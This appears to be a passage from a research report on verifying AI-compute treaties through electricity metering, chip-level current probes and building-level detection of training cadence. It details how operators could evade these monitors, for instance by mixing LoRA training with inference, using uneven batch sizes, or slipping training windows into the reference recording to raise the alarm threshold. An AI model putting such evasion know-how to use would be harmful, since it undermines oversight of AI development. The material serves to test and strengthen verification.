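Even with every check and assumption in place, the site could hide more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The verifier would need a bound of about 0.018 to rule out a run of that size, but a bound of 0.18 would be enough to rule out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

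The figure of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> is about twice what the error budget allows at 2.53 picojoules per operation. The two differ because the bound of 0.059 allows about 47 watts of hidden work on an A100, more than a tenth of the chip's 400-watt power limit, while the error budget allows only about 69 watts for each 1,400-watt accelerator and its share of the server. Much of the difference comes from the error budget's guess that overhead is predictable to within 1%, so that guess is worth testing before relying on the lower figure.

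Kimpson and colleagues don't give a bound for a whole facility, so the multiplication above is only a rough guide. For instance, the reduction from 0.071 to 0.059 depends on the chip being busy throughout the observation. At a large site, the operator could concentrate the declared work on some chips, leave others idle, and use the power saved for hidden work elsewhere.

If a site has different kinds of server, its operator may be able to hide work by changing which server does which task. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, and another can do either 200 of A or 100 of B, all with the same amount of power. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but secretly swaps the tasks. It completes 400 units of work while declaring 200, and the meter readings match the declaration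 perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to assign work to the servers that do it efficiently, which should be acceptable to honest operators because they would want to do so anyway.

### Checking for undeclared chips

A simpler test, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, checks only whether the site contains more chips than the operator declared. The verifier calculates the expected power draw from the number and type of declared chips, then compares it with the actual draw.

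The test works best when the site is almost fully loaded or almost switched off. If the 71,000 declared accelerators can draw at most 100 megawatts, a reading of 110 megawatts is strong evidence of extra equipment. But if they are drawing only 70 megawatts, the operator could add about 21,000 undeclared accelerators, drawing another 30 megawatts, without exceeding the maximum. To detect them, the verifier would need to predict the power from the declared work, and the error budget would apply again.

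Under a treaty that pauses AI work entirely, a verifier could detect much smaller violations with the same meter. Suppose the operator switches off all its accelerators and the site's remaining equipment draws 2 megawatts. An error of 1.5% would then be 30 kilowatts, and the verifier could detect an excess of about 100 kilowatts, or roughly 70 accelerators. Even if the prediction were off by 10%, the verifier could detect 500 accelerators. Scher and Thiergart propose verifying such a shutdown through power readings and knowledge of the site's own generators. They add that inspectors could confirm a partial shutdown visually, since chips stacked on a table are clearly not in use.

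Mixed equipment makes power accounting much harder. Scher and Thiergart warn about sites that combine AI chips with ordinary servers, or older chips with newer ones. If ordinary servers made up 20 of the example site's 100 megawatts, and the verifier could predict their power draw only to within 10%, the smallest detectable excess would rise from 4.9 to about 7.7 megawatts.

A power meter cannot detect an operator replacing declared chips with newer ones that do more work for the same power. If work per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, a chip does about 2.6 times as much work per watt as one from two years earlier. An operator could secretly replace 10 megawatts of the site's declared accelerators with models two years newer that draw the same total power. In 90 days, the newer chips could complete the declared work and another 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To catch this, the verifier would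 need to inspect the chips or check their signed identifiers. The identifiers would help only if the verifier could also confirm that they were signed by the chips in the servers.

Baker and colleagues also describe a method that uses chip-hours, so the verifier doesn't have to convert watts into operations. The verifier counts the hours each chip was active and subtracts an estimate of the chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared work. Any remaining hours are unexplained. A meter measuring the power supplied to each server would be accurate enough to show whether the server was active.

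Deciding what counts as efficient is difficult. Baker and colleagues cite chip utilization ranging from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. If the verifier assumed 50% but an honest operator reached only 40%, the declared work would account for four-fifths of the chip-hours. At the example site, that would leave 31 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Treating all of those hours as suspicious would cause constant false alarms, while ignoring them would allow more hidden training than the energy test does. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what operators achieve in practice and helping less efficient operators improve.

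### Splitting a run across sites

A verifier that monitors each site separately could miss a run divided among several. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement would consider dividing a run this way, and they conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

Suppose an operator splits a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations equally among undeclared accelerators at ten sites like the one in the example. Each site would draw an extra 0.45 megawatts and have about a 9% chance of setting off its alarm, compared with 5% if it ran no undeclared accelerators. The chance of at least one alarm among the ten sites would be 61%, but it would be 40% even if none of them ran undeclared accelerators. A single alarm would therefore be weak evidence of an undeclared run.

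Adding the ten residuals together gives a better test for small excesses spread over many sites. How much better depends on whether the sites' errors are independent. If they are, they partly cancel, and the verifier could detect a combined excess of about 16 megawatts, equivalent to a run of 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If every site has the same error, for example because the verifier calibrated all its predictions on one unusual batch of chips, the errors don't cancel, and the smallest detectable excess would be 49 megawatts, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Using different reference chips and meters at different sites would help keep the errors independent.

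Splitting would do less to hide a larger run. Ten equal parts of a 10<sup>26</sup> run would each draw 4.5 megawatts, and each site would have a 91% chance of setting off its own alarm. To hide the run, the operator would need more sites, more time or idle declared chips. The sites would also have to exchange updates to the model, which would create network traffic that the verifier could look for.

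An operator could also hide a large run by declaring it as several smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for registries that record only basic information about each job. If the operator declared a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations as six unrelated runs, each below 10<sup>25</sup>, the energy use would match the declaration. The verifier would have to compare the models, perhaps by checking whether one run began with the weights that another produced.

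Undeclared sites are even harder to monitor because they have no verifier's meter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes looking for unusually high electricity use and then inspecting the site in person. It notes that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs specialized infrastructure such as large transmission lines. A site with 3,200 accelerators, however, would draw only 4.5 megawatts plus cooling, about as much as a few thousand homes, and could be mistaken for an ordinary factory. For runs near 10<sup>25</sup> operations, tracking where the chips were sold would probably be a better way to find such a site than looking for high electricity use.

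## Recognizing training in the current drawn by one chip

Hidden training on declared chips that would otherwise be idle may use too little extra energy to set off a site's alarm. But it would still change how each chip draws current from moment to moment, which a probe on the chip's supply cable can record. Two studies from autumn 2026 used such recordings to look for training on NVIDIA's H200. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a classifier on examples of training, inference and other work. Kimpson built a detector using only recordings of permitted work and used it to flag anything that looked different.

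### What the probe measures

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a voltage in the loop, but a steady current induces none. Gargiulo and Kulp's coil responds to fluctuations from 34 cycles a second to 30 million cycles a second, so it can't directly detect the cycle of a large training run, which repeats about once a second.

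The training cycle still shows up indirectly. A busy chip's current fluctuates many times a second, and these fluctuations grow and shrink as the chip moves between tasks. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the average strength of the fluctuations in each 2-millisecond slice. The resulting curve, called the envelope, rises and falls with the training cycle.

They took about 10 million samples a second, but almost all the signal's power lay below 20,000 cycles a second. Their classifier stayed at least 92% accurate as they reduced the sampling rate in steps to about 38,000 a second. A real monitor could therefore use cheaper equipment and store much less data.

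The sensor built into the GPU would be too slow, even if the verifier trusted it. For *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used built-in sensors to record 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. They took a reading every 100 milliseconds and warn that the data don't show changes faster than that.

### Why the weight update stands out

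The slower recordings do show the main stages of each kind of work. Wang and colleagues found that during fine-tuning, the forward pass draws high power briefly. The backward pass, which does about twice as much arithmetic, lasts longer, and its power varies more. Power drops sharply when the program pauses to save a copy of the model.

A chatbot answers a prompt in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and draws a lot of power for a short time. In the second, called decode, it generates the reply one token at a time. Decode takes longer but draws less power, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

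Neither high power nor a repeating power pattern is enough on its own to identify training. Prefill also uses a lot of power. Wang and colleagues found that a chatbot's power also repeats when the number of requests in progress is fixed, because requests that start together finish at about the same time and new ones replace them together.

The optimizer update is more distinctive, because inference never changes the weights. During the update, the chip fetches each weight and its gradient, does a few calculations and writes the new weight back, whereas in a matrix multiplication it reuses each number many times after fetching it. *FORGE* (2026), a proposal for reducing the memory that training needs, explains that memory speed limits the update for this reason, while the arithmetic units do little. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the update appears as a quiet interval between two noisier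 ones.

For a model with 8 billion weights, the optimizer's update has to read about 15 gigabytes of gradients, which takes an H200 roughly 3 milliseconds. It also has to read and rewrite the weights and the optimizer's own records, so the whole update probably takes a few tens of milliseconds. A reading every 100 milliseconds could easily miss it.

*FORGE* and several earlier methods save memory by changing the weights during the backward pass, so training programs that use them have no separate update step. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of training included no such program, so it is unclear how well their classifier would recognize one.

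### A classifier that learns examples of training

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. They ran each of 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, in inference and in three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and gradient accumulation (which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update). The other recordings came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, random-number generation and idling.

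They calculated 30 features from each recording. Most describe how the signal's power is spread across slow and fast fluctuations, and the rest describe the envelope, for example how regularly it repeats. No feature depends on the overall size of the current, so an operator couldn't change the verdict by scaling the whole signal down.

The classifier first decides whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on models not in its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

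They then made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The table gives 95% uncertainty ranges for the share of these recordings that the classifier detected. The last column shows how much the disguise slowed training on four of the models, compared with undisguised full fine-tuning.

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on no disguises | Detected by a classifier trained on the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
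|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update split into pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttled training | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA training mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

A training run that lost 69% of its speed would take more than three times as long. Scher and Thiergart worried in 2024 that an operator might disguise training as inference with a slowdown of only about 20%. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by more than that, and three of them still failed. However, Scher and Thiergart think a determined government might accept a run that takes twice as long, so the slowdown alone might not deter a state.

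The fourth disguise was also the hardest for Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier used the chip's own telemetry and detected it 43% of the time. The disguise works because the weight update takes up only about 1% of the five-second recording, so it hardly affects the classifier's features, which describe the whole recording.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the quietest moment in a recording:

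dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope ÷ median of the envelope)

A steady signal has a dip depth near zero. The disguised LoRA recordings typically had a depth of about 0.68, meaning the fluctuations at the quietest moment were only about a third as strong as usual. The rule changes a recording's label from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold, which is between 0.32 and 0.47 depending on the version of the classifier. The rule also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10,000 cycles a second, because an idle chip is also quiet but has a different mix of frequencies.

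With the rule, the classifier trained on the other three disguises detected 98–100% of the disguised LoRA recordings. The rule also raised that classifier's false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points on ordinary recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp had not used to set the threshold. If the classifier checks each chip every five seconds, that increase could add more than 400 false alarms per chip each day.

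Gargiulo and Kulp also designed the rule after they knew which disguise it had to detect. A new disguise might again evade the classifier until someone studies that disguise. When they trained the classifier on all four disguises but tested it on new models, it detected 86–100% of the disguised LoRA recordings even without the rule. An unfamiliar disguise therefore seems to be a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model.

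### A check that learns only the declared work

A verifier could avoid predicting every disguise. Scher and Thiergart proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code, so that they can confirm a chip is doing permitted work while they record it. Afterwards, the inspectors would need only the measurements, and would return to the code if the readings no longer matched the recording.

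Scher and Thiergart expect this to work better than a classifier trained elsewhere, partly because the recordings come from the operator's own chips, models and software. The verifier then doesn't have to assume that its laboratory examples resemble the operator's.

Kimpson tested the idea with a language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson split the reference recording into two parts and cut both into five-second windows. The detector learned what declared work looks like from the 680 windows in one part, and the 340 in the other were used to set how unusual a window had to be to get flagged.

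The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each window from the rest. An unusual window separates after only a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that about 5% of the windows in the threshold set would score above it.

The 62 runs also included ordinary training and training disguised in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it at the same time as inference, making its timing irregular, adding padding, and capping the chip's power. The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, disguised or not, although its reference contained no training. Kimpson measured these rates on recordings used during development, so they may be slightly optimistic.

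The monitor's results come from a separate test day. Training ran in 188 short episodes between stretches of declared inference, and the monitor detected every episode. In 47 of them, an alarm was already active when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detections only if the alarm had mostly been off during the gaps between episodes. In the other 141, the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

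On the same day, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was active for only about 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarm during those 28 minutes of decode, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day. The test day included no prefill.

The check also had little room for error. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score for any window of hidden training was 0.658. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the calibration runs, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. Even at 0.641, the check would have caught every window of hidden training, but a small change in the chip's behavior could eliminate the margin.

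An alarm means only that the chip ran something undeclared. Non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, and a training run that discarded all its weight updates also set it off. The score doesn't distinguish these cases from real training, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

### Comparing the two methods

Kimpson also ran several classifiers on the same recordings. In the hidden run that was hardest to detect, training shared the chip with inference and was not slowed down.

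| Detector | Windows of the hardest hidden run flagged | Prefill windows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check that learns only declared work | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier trained on this chip, with disguises | 100% | 4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, without disguises | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, with disguises | 100% | 100% |

The detectors in the first two rows had an advantage because they had already learned from the same prefill recordings. Even so, the last row shows a risk of using a ready-made classifier. After being trained on disguises, it caught the hidden run but also classified all prefill as training. A chatbot has to process a prompt before every reply, so an honest operator would constantly set off false alarms.

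The comparison is a little unfair to Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson rebuilt their classifiers with 25 features instead of 30 and a much lower sampling rate, and the rebuilt version was only 91% accurate on their own recordings. The two studies also filtered their signals differently.

A classifier trained on the monitored chip did almost as well as the declared-work check, and it raised no alarms during nearly an hour of non-AI work. So it might be the better choice under an agreement that lets operators run ordinary scientific programs without declaring them. If the agreement requires operators to declare everything, the declared-work check has the advantage of needing no examples of training, though its results then depend entirely on the reference recording.

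### How a faulty reference recording disables the check

Leaving a declared workload out of the reference usually causes constant alarms while that workload runs. Without idling in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged every prefill window. These alarms are a nuisance, but the verifier would notice the omission.

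The failure is harder to notice if a workload is missing from the learning set but present in the threshold set. Kimpson tested this with a detector that had learned only decode. When the threshold set also contained only decode, the threshold was 0.569, and the check flagged all idling and all training that ran alongside inference. Adding idling to the threshold set raised the threshold to 0.786, because idling had high scores. The check then stopped flagging idling, but it also stopped flagging any training that ran alongside inference, and it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training.

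An operator could get a similar result by running training while the verifier makes the recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of ordinary training to the original 340 in the threshold set was enough to stop the check from detecting any of the hardest hidden run. Those 18 windows amount to about 90 seconds of training in half an hour of recording.

The verifier allows 5% of the windows to exceed the threshold, which is 18 out of 358. Training windows have the highest scores, so 18 of them fill this allowance and the threshold rises to their level. If the verifier chooses a stricter allowance to reduce false alarms, fewer training windows are needed. With an allowance of 1%, four were enough, or about 20 seconds of training.

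The monitor's everyday behavior would not reveal the problem, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms on declared work. Even a test with ordinary training could mislead the verifier. After Kimpson added the 18 windows, the check still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but missed all of the hidden run.

Including training in the learning set has a different effect, because the detector then treats training as normal. With 50 training windows added to the 680 declared ones, or 7% of the total, the check flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run but still flagged all LoRA training. After Kimpson added 500 training windows, the check still flagged 35% of the windows from the run that shared the chip with inference, and it missed that run completely only at 1,000.

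Kimpson took the added windows from existing recordings of training. An operator who chose them carefully might need fewer.

### Making a recording the verifier can trust

The verifier has to make the reference recording on the operator's chip while it runs the operator's software. Kimpson compares this with the verification of nuclear warheads, where inspectors can check a warhead against a template but first need to know that the template came from a genuine warhead. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and make sure no training could take place during it.

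Scher and Thiergart admit it is unclear how much access inspectors would need to be confident of this. Reading the source code isn't enough if the operator can run something else. An attested program hash could help if the program can do only the declared work. Inspectors would also learn valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live at the site for a while with limited contact with their own government.

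The prompts could probably stay secret. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same signal when it answers questions about sports as about cybersecurity, so inspectors could watch it handle harmless prompts without seeing the sensitive ones. Their expectation is worth testing first, because the values a chip multiplies can change its power draw considerably.

The reference needs to cover more than one session. When Kimpson built one from about four minutes of a single decode run, the check flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode on other days. With the full reference, which covered several sessions, it flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run. Three of those five runs were part of the reference, but the check did equally well on the other two. Results for idling were less consistent, with the check flagging 9% of the idle windows in the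 threshold set but only 0.1% of those on the test day.

The verifier should then test the finished monitor on declared work that was kept out of the reference, to see how many false alarms to expect, and on known training, to see whether the monitor detects it. The known training should include the cases that are hardest to detect, such as training that shares a chip with inference, because ordinary training is too easy to detect to be a good test. Under a ban on training, the test run could discard its weight updates so that it leaves no trained model, since the monitor flags that kind of run too.

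Inspectors would need to repeat much of this whenever the operator introduces a substantially different workload. Kimpson's reference covered one small model, while a large company may serve dozens and change its software every few weeks. Nobody has tested how well the method works with so many workloads. Each workload added to the reference might also make more kinds of hidden training look normal.

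### Moving from one chip to a data center

Both studies used a single H200, so it isn't known whether their detectors would work on other GPU models or even on another H200. Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than today's largest models. Frontier models run on many chips at once, and chips exchanging data with each other would add new patterns to the current during both training and inference.

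The disguises were fairly simple. Kimpson's did not adapt to the detector or include LoRA training mixed with inference, which had been the hardest case for the earlier classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp describe their four disguises as a starting point. A state's engineers could keep adjusting a disguise against a copy of the detector until it worked.

Installing the probes would also be difficult. The H200 in these tests was the NVL version, a plug-in card with its own supply cable, though it also draws some current through its slot, which the probe doesn't measure. GPUs in many large training servers sit on a shared circuit board and may have no separate cable to clamp.

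There would also be too many false alarms to investigate individually. If each of the 71,000 accelerators at the example site caused one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 8,000 an hour. Since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together. But a software update could also set off thousands of simultaneous alarms.

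Monitoring a random sample of chips would be more practical. A hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 90 days would occupy about 3,200 of the site's accelerators. If the verifier put probes on 100 accelerators at random, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was part of the run, and the sample would produce about 11 false alarms an hour at Kimpson's rate. An operator who could see the probes would train on other chips, so the verifier would have to move the probes without warning or conceal which ones were active. A meter on the building's supply, where Kimpson and colleagues look for the cadence of training, avoids this problem because every chip draws its power through it.

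## Recognizing training at the building's electricity meter

One chip's brief weight update is too small to see in the power draw of thousands of chips. A large training run still changes the whole building's power draw, because its chips all compute at the same time and then wait at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for this pattern in October 2026. They have tested it only on simulated power data, so none of its detection rates comes from a real building.

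### Why training has a rhythm

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the rhythm in training's power use, drawing on the experience of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. A GPU's power can fall from near its maximum while it computes to almost its idle level while it exchanges gradients, so a single data center's power can swing by tens of megawatts. In a recording from a large job on H100 servers, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

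Even the electricity company can see the power swings that a data center's workload causes. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) cites a year-long record from Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which power swung about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first took this for a grid stability problem, but the data centers' workload was causing it.

A chatbot service's power draw lacks the rhythm of training because each server handles its own requests, so the servers' ups and downs happen at different times and largely cancel. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts, the total swings by a megawatt when they vary in step, but typically by only about 10 kilowatts when they vary independently, because the sum of independent variations grows with the square root of their number.

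The rate of training steps in a real run also drifts. Each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs, so one overheating GPU or congested network link slows the entire run. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which such faults cut the speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency can therefore miss a run even when its operator isn't trying to hide it.

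### The simulated data center

Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training's power draw on one from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of risks to the grid. In that model, each training cycle lasts about 0.7 to 2 seconds. The chips compute for 55–80% of the cycle and then exchange data, during which their power drops by about 30%. Ko and Zhu based these figures on published measurements, but note that data from the newest data centers are not public. Kimpson and colleagues added the slow drift.

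They had to write the inference model themselves and have not compared it with recordings of a real service. They deliberately made its fluctuations strong. In the frequency range they searched, inference varied more than training overall, but its variation was spread over many frequencies.

In each simulated building, one large job accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector receives five minutes of readings, taken 20 times a second, and classifies the large job as training or inference.

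### Following the cadence as it drifts

The detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where a faint tone can also change pitch. It has three steps.

1. Divide the recording into 16-second stretches, each overlapping half of the one before. Five minutes gives 36 stretches. For each, calculate how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, spaced 0.0625 hertz apart.
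2. Divide each strength by the median for that stretch and take the natural logarithm. The result is the contrast. A contrast of 0 is typical of the stretch, and a contrast of 2.2 means a fluctuation about nine times as strong. This step prevents a general rise in power from looking like a rhythm.
3. Find the path through the stretches that collects the most contrast, choosing one frequency in each. Moving to a neighboring frequency costs one point, moving two places costs two, and so on.

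The score is the best path's average:

V = (1/N) × max [ΣL − λ × Σ(places moved)]

Here N is the number of stretches, L is the contrast at each point on the path, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each place moved. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying every combination. At each stretch it keeps only the best path so far to each of the 23 frequencies.

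The invented grid below covers three frequencies and four stretches of a training run that is speeding up. Bold numbers mark the best path.

| Frequency | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Stretch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 Hz | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | **2.6** |
| 0.938 Hz | −0.1 | 0.5 | **2.4** | 0.7 |
| 0.875 Hz | **2.2** | **2.0** | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The points along the path total 2.2 + 2.0 + 2.4 + 2.6 = 9.2. Subtracting 2 for its two moves leaves 7.2, so its score is 7.2/4 = 1.8. Staying at 0.875 hertz throughout would score only 0.98.

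Inference also produces high values, but in no particular order:

| Frequency | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Stretch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 Hz | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.938 Hz | 0.1 | −0.4 | **1.2** | **0.4** |
| 0.875 Hz | **−0.3** | **1.6** | −0.5 | 0.9 |

Jumping to the highest value in every stretch would collect 5.2 points but lose 4 for the jumps, for a score of 0.3. The best path scores 0.48. For full five-minute recordings in the simulation, an alarm threshold of about 0.91 gave false alarms in 1% of inference recordings.

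### Detection rates and the meter they require

At that threshold, the tracker detected every training run whose cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of those that drifted by 1.5 hertz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 hertz of drift and 23% at 0.4 hertz. Each rate comes from 200 simulated recordings of training and 200 of inference. A false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore only two inference recordings mistaken for training, and the true rate could easily be somewhat higher.

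The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels out the high and low parts of a one-second rhythm, and detection in the simulation fell to 32%. With one instantaneous reading a second, it fell to 33%. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter has no filter against fast fluctuations. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

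Meter accuracy matters much less for recognizing training than for measuring energy totals. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a meter error of about 0.5%, and the power fluctuations from inference exceeded this noise by a factor of about 10,000.

Many meters already in data centers are too slow. In Meta's racks, the power supplies average their readings over one second and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). The recorders that utilities use to watch the grid would be fast enough. They usually take 30 or 60 readings a second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. They also belong to someone other than the data center's operator, although a recorder at a substation may measure the combined power of several customers.

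Ordinary power supplies shouldn't blur the rhythm much. They make any change in a facility's power take at least roughly 50 milliseconds, a small part of a one-second cycle.

A slow cadence is a more serious problem. Choukse and colleagues report power swings as infrequent as once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes cycles of one to ten seconds. The tracker searches only for cycles shorter than about 3.3 seconds, so it could miss a very large run even if the operator did nothing to disguise it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest using longer stretches of data to search lower frequencies. Capturing 16 repetitions of a ten-second cycle would take a 160-second stretch, compared with 16 seconds for a one-second cycle. Stretches that long are practical when a run lasts for weeks, but nobody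 has published a test of this approach.

### Disguising the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways an operator who knows how the detector works might disguise the cadence of training, and measured the overhead of some of them on a single A100.

| Type of disguise | Lowest detection rate in five-minute windows | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between steps | 76% | 159% more time |
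| Larger drift of the cadence | 97% | 356% more time at one strong setting |
| Uneven work per step | 27% | No time lost, but 93% more compute to learn as much |
| Shifting step boundaries | 100% | Not measured |
| Cadence moved toward the edge of the searched range | 100% | Not measured |
| Gentler transitions between high and low power | 100% | Not measured |
| Dips partly or fully filled with other work | 100% | Only an upper limit measured |
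| Training mixed with other jobs | 100% | Not measured |

The tracker detected the run even when it made up only 20% of the workload, but the other 80% was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own cadences may have raised the score. In a separate test of other detectors, all of them caught a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work.

A hidden run could be a much smaller part of a site. At the 100-megawatt example site, training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 90 days would use 4.5% of the power, and a 30% dip in the training's power would change the site's total by about 1.4 megawatts. If the rest of the site were 1,000 independent chatbot servers, each as variable as the simulated service, their combined fluctuations would be around 1.2 megawatts. Those fluctuations would be spread over many frequencies, so the training might still stand out. This is a rough estimate,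 and the simulations did not include such a case.

Uneven work was the only disguise that often hid training from the tracker, and it did so only in extreme forms. The tracker missed at most 5% of windows with milder versions, 55% with the first extreme form and 73% with the strongest.

This disguise wastes training data instead of time. Before each weight update, a training program averages the gradients from a batch of examples. A larger batch gives a more reliable average, but with diminishing returns. Kimpson and colleagues use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018:

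progress per update = B/(B + B<sub>noise</sub>)

An update with batch size B makes B/(B + B<sub>noise</sub>) units of progress, where B<sub>noise</sub> describes how much the gradients differ between examples. In the small model that Kimpson and colleagues trained, B<sub>noise</sub> was about 14 units of work. Two ordinary updates of 8 units each would make 8/22 + 8/22 = 0.73 units of progress. One update of 2 units and one of 14 would use the same computation but make only 2/16 + 14/28 = 0.63, so the operator would need about 16% more computation to make the same progress, and more still if the batch sizes varied more.

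To measure the waste, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The first extreme form needed 267% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same quality, well above the 163% that the formula predicted. The strongest form needed 93% more, or 81% after they tuned the training settings for it. Nobody knows whether large models would need a similar increase. The formula implies a smaller one when gradients vary more between examples, because large batches are then less wasteful. If the 93% applied to the run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, its power would rise from 4.5 to about 8.7 megawatts, and the run would be much more likely to show up in the energy total.

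A better detector might recover some of the missed windows. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, detection rose from 45% to 61% for the first form and from 28% to 36% for the strongest.

### Adding up evidence over a day

A training run lasts for many five-minute windows, so the verifier can fail to flag most of them and still detect the run. But it can't raise an alarm at the first suspicious window, because a 1% false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day at an honest site.

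Kimpson and colleagues instead treat each window as a bet. They compare its score with those of 5,000 simulated inference windows and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. Then they convert p into a multiplier:

e = 1/(2√p)

| Share of inference windows with at least this score | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| About 0.02% (higher than all 5,000) | 35 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
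| 100% | 0.5 |

The verifier starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by the result for each window. An alarm sounds if the stake ever reaches 1,000. Two windows that beat all the inference examples would trigger it, as would five consecutive windows at the 1% level.

For an honest operator, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever multiplying a stake by 1,000. The verifier can therefore watch for as long as it likes without raising the false-alarm rate above 0.1%. In most honest runs the stake soon shrinks, because many small losses outweigh the occasional large gain. Over an hour of typical inference, it would fall to about a tenth of its starting value.

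In 2,000 simulated days of inference, the test raised three false alarms. It was then applied to 200 day-long runs with each extreme form of uneven work:

| Time watched | First form detected | Strongest form detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | Not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

More time would probably not catch the remaining 13% of runs, because the stake was not growing on average in nearly all of them. Whether a run escaped depended strongly on its underlying cadence, which the simulation chose at random. An operator who knew the detector could choose a cadence likely to escape, so the detection rate against such an operator may be lower than 87%.

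The guarantee about false alarms also depends on how closely the honest examples match real workloads. If a real chatbot service had a slight rhythm that the simulated one lacked, every window would raise the stake slightly, and an honest site would eventually trigger an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with recordings from the monitored building that are known to contain no training.

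### Other loads with a rhythm

Because the tracker responds to any regular cycle, Kimpson and colleagues simulated other loads that might be mistaken for training and tested them with three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker. The loads included a non-AI program that repeats a loop, a power controller that switches up and down, and a chatbot that receives requests in regular waves. Each classifier labeled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. A more sophisticated classifier can't solve this, because no meter can distinguish two loads that produce the same power trace.

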